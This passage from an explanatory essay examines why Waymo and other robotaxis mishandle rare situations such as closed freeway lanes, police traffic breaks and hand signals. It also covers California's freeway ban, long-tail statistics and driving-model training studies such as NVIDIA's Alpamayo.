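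In the recall report, Waymo described the defect as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and/or failing to recognise the construction zone, which are different faults. For the Phoenix events, Waymo wrote only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area events, it gave both causes, again joined by "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars had detected the closure and crossed the line of cones anyway.

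A car might do that because planning software usually adds up penalties for each possible path, for things like collision risk and broken rules, and picks the path with the lowest total. In an invented example, staying in lane near a merge, beside a truck that is drifting closer, might total 8, while slipping between two cones into a closed lane totals 5. The software would then choose the closed lane. That lane may even look like the safest place on the road, since it has no traffic. Slade's description of lanes merging is consistent with this explanation, although one passenger's account can't confirm it.

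Raising the penalty for crossing cones to 20 would fix this example but create new problems. The car might then stay in its lane while a skidding truck came towards it, or refuse to move when an officer waved it through the cones. No single penalty is right for every case. In the school-bus defect, two sensible rules also conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one. Better sensors would not have prevented either error.

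Waymo described its remedy in an amended report of 2 July. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help if a car enters a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway service on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

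The cars kept entering closed lanes. On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In all, Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

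Waymo says that none of these events caused a collision or an injury, but eleven events are too few to show that the danger is small. Even if each such entry had a 24% chance of ending in a crash, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no crashes in eleven entries. The true risk is probably much lower than 24%, since the cars are good at avoiding objects they detect.

### A roadblock that moves

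On 6 November, the day after the US 101 incident, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, one or more patrol cars join the freeway, turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with a crash.

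A Waymo tried to overtake and, as Rivers describes, drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

A traffic break has no cones, no fixed location and no hand signal aimed at a particular driver. Following the ordinary rules also leads to the wrong response, because drivers may normally overtake a slow vehicle and usually steer around a stationary police car with its lights on. Judging only by its move onto the shoulder, the Waymo probably detected the patrol car but misinterpreted it as an obstacle.

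The June remedy may not have covered this situation. Waymo had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and a traffic break on an open freeway doesn't look like one.

Human drivers can be puzzled too. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and his first one confused him. But he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving with flashing lights evidently didn't want to be overtaken. He knew no specific rule, but he could guess what the officer was trying to achieve.

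Within a week, on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from all freeways in the state. It made the order public on 17 November. The department cited both the US 101 closure and the traffic break, and concluded that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones had made the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It was concerned for the people working in those zones, and found that Waymo's earlier corrections had not solved the problem. The ban stays until Waymo satisfies the department that its cars can handle such situations.

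Waymo said the US 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". That may be fair per mile driven, but the eleven closed-lane incidents happened within six weeks, after every driverless car had received software meant to prevent them.

Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets, which affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, to "evaluate our performance". Its freeway driving is now limited to tests with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

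Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The first, numbered 26E086, covers closed freeway lanes and applies to 4,488 vehicles. The June recall covered only cars with the fifth-generation system, but this one also includes cars with the sixth, so the redesign did not remove the problem.

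Waymo says a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. Continuing is a separate error from entering, because a human driver who passes the cones by mistake will usually realise it within seconds from the machinery and the lack of traffic, then slow down and look for a way out. The June software was supposed to slow the cars in that situation. Waymo is still working on a new remedy, and for now it keeps the cars off freeways.

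### When the officer disappears from view

The second November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. It resulted from a collision, not from the I-280 traffic break. Claims Journal reported that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished installing an update on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

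In this case, the car apparently detected the officer, recognized the officer's authority and followed the directions. It seems to have failed at the last step, which is to retain an instruction after the person who gave it is out of view.

Tracking software helps explain why this is hard. A car's detectors examine the scene afresh many times a second, and a tracker links their detections so that the car can follow the same pedestrian from one frame to the next. Trackers usually drop an object that the detectors haven't found for a while, which makes sense for someone who has walked into a shop. But the car should still follow a person's instruction after losing sight of them.

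Engineers then have to decide how long the instruction should last. If the car drops a "stop" instruction too soon, it will pull out into cross traffic when a bus passes in front of the officer. If it keeps the instruction too long, it will block the junction after the officer has left and the traffic lights apply again. No fixed time limit suits both cases. A human driver sees that the bus is hiding the officer and that the cross traffic is still moving, and infers that the instruction almost certainly still holds.

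A remote assistant could rewind the video to see what the officer last signalled, but if the car's software no longer stores the instruction, nothing triggers a request for help.

Another difficulty, which Hogan raises, is that an officer may direct cars onto a detour that leads to a freeway, where a Waymo is not currently allowed to drive. A human driver would simply follow the officer, but the Waymo would have to either disobey the officer or leave its operational design domain.

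According to Tandon and colleagues, police officers and firefighters can currently override a car that has misunderstood them only by going through remote assistance or by having someone take over manually. Both cause delays, and these responders often have to make decisions within seconds. The survey recommends research on software that can interpret gestures and spoken instructions, and on planners that can act on them. A firefighter could then tell a car to back up, though the car would still have to verify that the speaker was a firefighter.

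The survey also points to IEEE P3474, a draft engineering standard, as a way to measure progress. The draft proposes a set of typical interactions between automated systems and people, such as meeting at a junction where it is unclear who should go first, and metrics for whether people can understand and predict the system's behavior. Unlike a gesture-recognition score, such tests would cover the whole process from a person's signal to the car's action.

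### Do human drivers do any better?

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. When Waymo updated its software in November 2025, it said it believed its cars now performed better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass buses improperly before deciding on the recall, but the company gave no figures from that review in its filing.

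Human drivers also passed the school bus in the Austin incident of 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but four other passenger vehicles passed the bus before the Waymo moved off, and a fifth passed it after following the Waymo, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo's remote assistant can't explain what the first four drivers did. This single incident can't show how often either human drivers or robotaxis pass school buses this way.

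A fair comparison of human drivers and self-driving cars needs to count how often each meets a stopped school bus and how often each then passes it. Waymo linked 12 citations to its defect over about seven weeks, at roughly two million miles a week, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. Miles are a poor substitute for encounters because the vast majority of those miles involved no school bus, and the citation count leaves out violations that nobody ticketed. Cameras on buses record the drivers who break the law, but to calculate a rate, researchers would also need to count the drivers who stop.

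The public accounts of these recalls don't compare self-driving cars with human drivers in work zones or under police direction. People do drive into closed lanes and misread officers, but they also have some advantages that are hard to quantify, such as seeing a worker's alarmed face or noticing that no other car is using the lane.

All of these recalls involve Waymo, but that isn't good evidence that its competitors do better. Waymo's cars cover several million miles a week, so they encounter more stopped buses and closed lanes than a small fleet would. An operator with a few dozen cars could have the same defect for a long time before anyone noticed.

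Even if Waymo's cars made such errors as often as human drivers do, the errors would probably cluster more. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, it has little effect on how other drivers read the next one. But Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a scene that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. This may be why the incidents came in groups, with five cars in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another and three at Burlingame. Several cars could drive through the same gap in a road crew's cones in one night.

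## Why do rare events remain after millions of miles?

Every Waymo car can receive the same software update, so one car's mistake can lead to a fix for thousands of others. The cars drive millions of miles a week, but whether they will soon stop making new mistakes depends on how many kinds of rare situation exist and how well the software learns from a handful of examples of each.

### How often a fleet meets something rare

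If a situation comes up once in 10 million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 830 years. Waymo's fleet, which was driving four million miles a week in February 2026, would meet it every two and a half weeks on average. If the mileage grew fivefold, the fleet would meet it about twice a week. Waymo plans growth of about that size, to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

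Self-driving cars can become safer per mile and still get more bad press, because they drive more miles. If engineers halve the chance that a car mishandles a given rare situation while mileage grows fivefold, there will be two and a half times as many incidents.

One situation this rare would be manageable, but there may be a great many. If there were 1,000, each arising once in 10 million miles, the fleet would meet one every 10,000 miles, or 400 times a week. Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situations that are individually rare but together occur regularly.

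In slides for a NASA workshop, Carnegie Mellon safety engineer Koopman (2018) showed why the number of kinds of surprise matters. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common, each turns up about 10 times in testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each turns up only once in 100 billion miles, so testing exposes about 1% of them. Even if the engineers fix every one they find, the average distance between surprises grows from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might not work when there are so many kinds of rare surprise.

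An ordinary situation can be new to the software. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common people think it is. His team found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor roadworks.

Ordinary things can also combine in new ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. Twenty yes-or-no details like these allow more than a million combinations, although most will never matter.

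### How much of the tail is still unseen?

Koopman's two imaginary worlds both produce about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so counting surprises isn't enough to tell them apart. A formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, can distinguish them by estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. *NOVA* (2026), a study of how AI systems make discoveries, gives the formula as *f*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds observed exactly once.

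Suppose an operator has logged 1,000 unusual events and sorted them by kind, and 200 of the kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new kind is 200/1,000, or 20%. The reasoning is that any event in the log could have arrived last. It would then have been of a new kind only if no other event in the log were of the same kind, which is true of 200 of the 1,000.

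In Koopman's example with 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind would appear several times in the log, so the estimate would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind in the log, and the estimate would be about 99%.

The estimate is fairly precise if the events are independent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/*n* for *n* observations, so the typical error for 1,000 events is at most about 2.5 percentage points. A University of Pennsylvania explainer, *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, notes that independence can fail when sampled animals move in herds. Robotaxi incidents also cluster. When five Waymos drove into a Phoenix construction zone on one day, a log that counted each car separately would have shown a kind of event seen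 five times, although the cars had met only one closure.

The answer also depends on how finely the operator divides events into kinds. An operator that treats every layout of cones as its own kind will find almost every event new, while one that treats all roadworks as a single kind will find very few. A sensible rule would be to count two events as the same kind if one fix would cover both.

One earlier example may also be too few to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to cover kinds of events with too few examples in the data, as well as those with none. Suppose another 100 kinds appear exactly twice in the same log. By the same reasoning, the chance that the next event belongs to a kind with at most one earlier example is (200 + 2 × 100)/1,000, or 40%.

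### Why networks learn little from rare failures

A neural network learns from batches of examples. The training software calculates how to adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce its error on each example, then applies the average adjustment for the batch. If one example in a million shows a dangerous situation and a batch holds 512 examples, only about one batch in 2,000 contains such an example.

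Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this problem the curse of rarity. They compare two ways of estimating the right adjustment to a model, one that uses all the training examples and one that counts only the safety-critical ones. Both are correct on average, but ordinary driving adds noise to the first. If a fraction ρ of the examples is safety-critical, the first estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second. Random error grows with the square root of the variance, so when ρ is one in a million, the first estimate's random error is at least 1,000 times as large.

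This result depends on the simplifying assumptions that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average to the adjustment and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether it is safety-critical. Liu and Feng think the second assumption is most realistic early in training, when the network's numbers are still close to random.

Developers could train a network mostly on rare examples, but they would have to find them first. As Liu and Feng (2022) explained in an earlier version of the paper, the network needs recordings of near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn how a crash was avoided. Even a crash recording may consist mostly of uneventful driving. Standard methods for unbalanced data usually cope with up to about 1,000 ordinary examples for each rare one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. TheIMBALANCE grows as cars become safer,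 because they produce fewer failures to learn from.

Liu and Feng disagree with the usual account of the long tail. They argue that the main difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events in a very complex environment, and that the shape of the distribution isn't essential. Their argument concerns learning, since a rare event can be hard to learn even if it is the only kind left. Koopman's arithmetic is compatible with this because it concerns the separate task of finding the events. Finding 100,000 kinds would be hard even if the network could learn each from one example.

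The theorem describes training on randomly drawn data, so it is best read as a reason to choose data carefully. It doesn't prove that networks can't learn to handle rare events.

### How small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

A car can also create its own rare situations. Many driving models learn to imitate human drivers from recordings of what the drivers saw and did. A good human driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb. If the model steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position that the recordings barely cover, where the model is more likely to make another mistake.

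*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell on how mistakes can accumulate when a model imitates a human expert. If the model makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, it may make as many as *T*²ε mistakes on average over *T* decisions. The model has *T* chances to make a first mistake, each with probability of about ε, and one mistake can cause mistakes in up to *T* later decisions.

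For example, a model that makes ten decisions a second makes 100 in ten seconds. If it errs 0.01% of the time and the errors don't affect each other, it will make 0.01 mistakes on average. The quadratic bound allows 100² × 0.0001, or one mistake. This is a worst case, and most small steering errors are easy to correct, but Ross and colleagues note that some problems do reach it.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") expands a model's training data to include the situations that its own driving errors lead to. The trained model drives, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the model and repeat the process.

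With enough rounds, the bound on extra mistakes falls to roughly *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate that any single model could achieve on the situations collected during training. The factor *u* limits the number of extra mistakes one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can quickly recover, as from a slight drift in an empty lane, *u* is small and mistakes grow only in proportion to time. If recovery is impossible, as when a flood is already carrying the car away, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears.

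A safety driver who takes the wheel can provide corrections of this kind, so supervision may improve the software as well as prevent crashes. But DAgger covers only the situations the model reaches during data collection. If the car never encounters a police traffic break in that period, it will get no correction for one.

### What improves with more data

Several companies have used open-loop and closed-loop tests to measure how driving models improve with more data or computing power. An open-loop test compares the model's planned path with the path a human driver took in a recording. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator and its actions change what happens next, so errors can build up.

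*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes 84 models that Waymo trained on recordings of 5.6 million miles driven by safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of a scene and predicted how up to eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. As computing power increased, the prediction error fell, following a power law plus a constant. Larger training runs also led to fewer failures in closed-loop tests, which were 30-second simulated drives. A drive counted as a failure if the model caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had.

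The constant in the power law is a floor that more computing power would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified scene descriptions the models received. If so, better data could lower it, but it may instead reflect how unpredictable people are.

The study is encouraging about driving in general but provides much less evidence about rare events. Its closed-loop result combines all failures, so it doesn't show whether the unusual ones became rarer too. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates the data. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles on average, a random sample of 5.6 million miles has a 57% chance of containing no examples of it. Waymo's sample was not purely random, since the researchers filtered it for interesting and diverse scenes,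 and the company has many more miles to draw on.

Waymo's cars can also learn from the driving they observe around them, including other people's odd manoeuvres. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on other road users' movements, 10 miles of observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations by the car's own driver.

Results from the chipmaker NVIDIA are less encouraging. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple camera-based model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. From the trend, they estimated that reducing its open-loop error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and that a 5% reduction would take 273,000. A larger network matched the smaller one's accuracy with 63% less data, so the model was part of the limit. But in closed-loop tests on two quiet highway routes, driving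 stopped improving after 256 hours of training data, and the car still left the drivable area about once a kilometre. Naumann and colleagues blame this partly on the drift into unfamiliar states described above, and suggest DAgger as a remedy.

Robotaxi software is far more capable than this model, which received only the current camera images. The study is useful mainly as a warning that better imitation of recordings doesn't guarantee better driving. Waymo's study did find that imitation and driving improved together, perhaps because it used a different kind of model and a different test.

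The most direct evidence on uncommon situations comes from *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and its academic partners. The team collected four million driving demonstrations and sorted them into 23 types of scenario. Each doubling of the data reduced average open-loop error by about 12% (a power law with exponent −0.188). In closed-loop tests, the safety score rose quickly at first and then more slowly.

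Zheng and colleagues then added examples of two types of scenario that the model handled badly, while keeping the total at two million demonstrations. For one type, joining a highway from a side road, they increased the number of examples from 643 to 2,569, and the error fell by 22.8%. By the overall trend, a similar reduction in average error would take four times as much data of every kind, or six million more demonstrations. The comparison is rough because one scenario may not follow the average trend, but it suggests that well-chosen data is far more efficient.

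They also removed two types of scenario from the training data to test whether the model could handle them using what it learned from the rest. With 50,000 demonstrations, it did worse on the missing types than on similar ones it had trained on. With two million, the gap was much smaller, and on one missing type, steering around obstacles on a highway, the model even did better than on the similar scenarios in its data. It had apparently combined what it learned from highway driving and from passing obstacles slowly. This is a reason for optimism about rare events, although the test was open-loop and both missing scenarios were fairly ordinary.

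Even the scarcest of these types had hundreds of examples, so the study doesn't show what happens with one or two. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), by Mobileye, which sells driving systems, argues that adding data alone brings diminishing returns on rare cases. Mobileye's software searches recordings for recurring failures, such as missing partly hidden pedestrians, and a simulator then generates more examples. The company does not try to train against "black swans", combinations so unusual that they will essentially never happen again.

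### Does a heavy tail mean that people will always be needed?

Koopman (2025) argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that there are too many rare situations to find and fix one at a time, and that learned software tends to be over-confident in situations outside its training. People meet unfamiliar situations too, but they can often tell that something is wrong and slow down while they work out what to do. Koopman therefore expects computers to do most of the driving and people to help with the rest. He predicts that companies won't fully remove the human driver this decade, and probably not in the next one either.

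The first step of this argument is plausible but unproven. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his 2018 slides. An operator with a well-sorted log could check it with the Good-Turing estimate, but a few dozen incidents in public recall filings are not enough. Koopman also accepts that cars don't have to handle every possible case, as long as the risk from the remaining ones is acceptable. He thinks reaching that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

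Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails, and cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Freeway closures may be another example. Wilkins reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) that the last three closed-lane incidents came days after another software update.

But school buses and roadworks aren't rare. Tech Brew (2026) makes the same point about many of the mishaps Waymo and Zoox have had as they expand. These failures are weak evidence for a heavy tail, because they involve situations the engineers already knew about. They suggest that people may still be needed for some common situations, whether or not the tail is heavy.

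Even if the tail is heavy, a car may not need to solve every problem it meets. It could detect that it can't handle a situation and stop somewhere safe. Koopman accepts this if the car does it without unreasonable risk, but notes that a stop can leave passengers stranded until a person helps. People would then be needed more to free stuck cars than to prevent crashes, and very few might be enough. If each of 20,000 cars got stuck once a month and each case took 10 minutes to resolve remotely, about five people on duty at any time could handle the average load, but not a city-wide power cut that stopped hundreds of cars at once.

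This reply depends on the car detecting that it has a problem, which over-confident software may fail to do. A manoeuvre meant to make things safe can also be dangerous. After a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, it moved again as an intended safety measure and dragged her underneath it.

Many rare events also call for the same response. A mattress, a ladder and a loose goat in the road are three different kinds of object, but slowing down and going around works for all of them. As *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes, a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even if the developers never saw one like it. In the invented log of 1,000 events, perhaps only 10 of the 200 kinds that appear once would need a response the car doesn't already have. The chance that the next event requires something truly new would then be about 1%, not 20%.​ 

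This is probably the strongest reply to Koopman, but it works better for objects than for instructions. Slowing down and going around is the wrong response to a patrol car that is holding back traffic. The two stop signs in Koopman's example also require different behaviour, even though the scenes are nearly identical.

A company can also reduce the number of rare events its cars encounter by limiting where and when they drive. A service that avoids freeways won't encounter freeway closures, and one that shuts down before a storm will encounter fewer floods. Mobileye describes the long tail of rare events as the difference between tightly limited robotaxi services and cars that can drive almost anywhere. But a company has to set these limits in time, as the Atlanta flood showed, and some rare events can happen on any street.

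Expanding to new places adds more kinds of rare events. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026) reported that Waymo's cars, which it was then deploying in 15 US cities, kept meeting new and unexpected situations. Koopman lists some local situations from Pittsburgh, such as chairs that residents leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green.

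New failures in new cities fit Koopman's argument, but they would also occur if each city had a short list of local oddities that engineers could work through in a few months. Telling these two explanations apart requires knowing how many new kinds of event each city adds per million miles. If the fifteenth city adds nearly as many as the second, the tail is probably heavy. If it adds far fewer, most of what the cars learned elsewhere carries over, and each new city should need less human help than the last.

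## Do reasoning models and synthetic data solve rare cases?

Driving logs contain few examples of each rare event. To compensate, some developers build their driving software on a model that has already learned about the world from text, pictures and video. Others use simulators and generated video to create more examples. Both approaches have raised test scores, but to reduce the need for supervision, they would have to enable a car on public roads to handle scenes that its makers never recorded.

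### From images to words to a path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text and outputs a driving path, often with a written explanation. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, and then train it to drive.

Reasoning models might use general knowledge to fill gaps in the driving data. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of a ball that rolls into the street. A company's recordings may include very few children chasing balls, but a model that has learned from general text that children chase balls could slow the car before any child appears. It might also infer that a cone on the bonnet of a car doesn't mark a closed lane. Yu and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck in automated driving is shifting from perception to reasoning, though they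 don't consider perception solved.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a well-documented example. The version described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) receives two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, the car's own recent movements and, optionally, a route instruction. An encoder turns each image into numerical units called tokens, the same kind of unit language models use for text. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The language model processes the tokens and writes a sentence or two explaining, for example, that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers.

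A second network then uses the images and the explanation to produce the path. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they form a plausible series of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. A standard formula for vehicle motion converts these into positions for the next 6.4 seconds.

### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo

NVIDIA started with its own vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason, which it had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. In the first stage of driving training, the model learned to output paths by studying recordings of human driving. The company's full dataset covers 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries.

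In the second stage, the model learned to write explanations by training on 700,000 labelled video segments. Each label connects a driving decision to causes visible in the two seconds before it. Without that rule, a labeller who had watched the whole clip might attribute the car's braking to a pedestrian who had not yet appeared. AI models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, and people wrote or checked a smaller share.

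The third stage was reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers for the same scene, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored well if another AI model graded its explanation highly, its path matched the explanation, and the path stayed close to the human driver's while avoiding collisions and jerky movements.

NVIDIA compared a model trained to write explanations with one trained on the same clips without them. On difficult recordings, explanations reduced the average path error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, or about 12%. On more ordinary ones, the reduction was about 5%. If reasoning helps, one would expect a larger gain in difficult scenes. But the error was measured on the best of six proposed paths, and a car has to choose one without knowing which is best.

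NVIDIA also had the models drive in 75 difficult 20-second simulated scenes. The model with explanations left the drivable area in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the other. It had close encounters with other road users in 3% of scenes rather than 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The average distance between these events, counting close encounters only when the car was at fault, hardly changed (0.87 against 0.86 km). The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

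### Manufacturing rare events

Engineers can build a rare scene from digital models of roads, vehicles and animals. They can also reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D and render what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken another path. AlpaSim, the simulator in NVIDIA's test, works this way. Generative video models can also produce views that no camera recorded.

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses generated video to make dashcam footage useful for training. Dashcams capture many rare events, but they usually face forwards, and driving models often need several views. The system first estimates how the dashcam moved. To create a side view, it shifts the pixels from the front view where the two views overlap. For a rear view, it reuses earlier front images, which show the road the car has since passed. A video model fills in the rest. The rare events are therefore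 real, even though some of the images are synthetic.

Liu and colleagues trained Alpamayo-R1 further on different mixtures of data and tested it in AlpaSim. Each cell in the table shows the simulator's driving score (higher is better), followed by the collision rate.

| Further training | Complex intersections | Cyclists | Uncommon vehicles | Work zones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457; 71.4% | 0.534; 50.0% | 0.575; 50.0% | 0.683; 50.0% | 0.534; 58.8% |
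| 10,000 random drives | 0.659; 25.0% | 0.670; 0% | 0.733; 0% | 0.936; 0% | 0.716; 11.1% |
| Random drives and rare events, real views | 0.743; 0% | 0.688; 0% | 0.758; 0% | 0.938; 0% | 0.764; 0% |
| Random drives and rare events, synthetic views | 0.747; 0% | 0.662; 0% | 0.717; 0% | 0.935; 0% | 0.748; 0% |
| The same, plus synthetic views from Waymo clips | 0.699; 12.5% | 0.689; 0% | 0.765; 0% | 0.950; 0% | 0.748; 5.6% |

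Synthetic views worked almost as well as real ones, so large stores of dashcam video could be useful for training. But most of the improvement came from the random drives, which cut the collision rate from 58.8% to 11.1% before the model trained on any extra rare events. The random drives may have mainly helped the model adapt to the cameras in this test.

The sample is also small. Liu and colleagues simulated 53 events, but the averages in the table match only 18: eight intersections, two cyclists, six uncommon vehicles and two work zones. If the table covers 18 events, the rare-event data eliminated two collisions. A model with a true collision rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 18 events without a crash.

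Adding the Waymo clips improved the model's scores for three types of event but made it worse at complex intersections. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a mismatch, because the Waymo clips include relatively few scenes where people direct traffic or cones mark the route. Extra data on rare cases therefore helps most when it resembles the situations the car will meet, but developers can't know all of those in advance.

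The results also depend on the test. NVIDIA found close encounters in 3% of its difficult scenes, while Liu and colleagues, testing the model before further training, found collisions in more than half of theirs. Alpamayo 1.5, a later version, did no better without further training, colliding in 61.1% of scenes.

### Do driving models cope with surprises?

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much surprises harm driving, using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Comparing them separates the effect of the surprise from everything else that makes the route difficult. The pairs cover 17 kinds of surprise.

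Seven learned driving models each drove every route three times. On average, their success rate was 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the matching ordinary ones. A rule-based driver with perfect information from the simulator completed 95% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them could be completed.

The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored the four strongest models on a measure that combines success with driving quality. Scores fell by 7% when the models had to slow down for something unfamiliar, 34% when they had to steer around it, and 54% when they needed an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The models mostly ignored harmless oddities, as they should.

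This is relevant to the argument that a car can treat many rare objects alike by slowing down and going around them. The models could often transfer slowing down to new objects, but not going around them. They seemed to depend on familiar cues. One model's score at roadworks fell from 100 to zero when the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign, even though the simulator gave the model the exact position of every object. Another scene had a wall across the road, usually printed with a life-size picture of a road. All four models, including one with lidar, scored about 100 on the ordinary version of the scene and zero with the wall.

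Including a language model did not reliably help. SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model, lost 23% of its combined score on the unfamiliar routes, while two strong models without a language component lost 15% and 17%. Orion, which also uses a language model, lost only 8%, but it drove much worse to begin with.

These research models learned to drive in a simulator with a limited set of objects. Robotaxi companies have far more varied data, and Li Auto's experiment with missing scenario types suggested that variety helps a model generalise. Gerstenecker and colleagues regard coping with surprises in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for coping with them on real roads.

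### Recordings of real rare events

Waymo's end-to-end dataset avoids the problem of artificial scenes by using recordings of real driving. It contains 4,021 segments of rare and risky events, which make up less than 0.003% of daily driving, according to ByteDance's *UniUGP* (2025). A model receives images from all around the car, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and must predict the car's path for the next five seconds. A reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's 2025 challenge on this kind of task, according to NVIDIA's researchers.

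The events are real, but the test is open-loop, so a small steering error can't put the car in a position unfamiliar to the model. Five seconds is also too short to show whether a car would stay stopped for a school bus or find its way out of a closed lane.

Motional's nuReasoning dataset adds written reasoning to real scenes. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, reports 20,000 clips with 247,000 annotations. Some annotations explain where things are or why a decision was right, and others describe what might have happened if the driver had acted differently. The scenes include debris, animals, lane closures and people emerging from behind obstacles.

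Motional selected these clips, about 105 hours in total, from 10,000 hours of human driving. They are about 1% of the driving, so many of them must be uncommon rather than extremely rare. Kannan's announcement includes no results showing that models trained on the clips drive better. A public challenge may provide such results, and Motional planned to choose its winners in December 2026.

### Does the written reasoning control the car?

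An explanation is useful to engineers and investigators only if it reflects why the car moved as it did. NVIDIA measured how often Alpamayo's planned path matched its explanation. After the second stage of training, the consistency score was 0.62, where 1 means they always matched. In one example, the explanation correctly described stopping at a stop sign and then driving on, but the planned path kept the car stopped.

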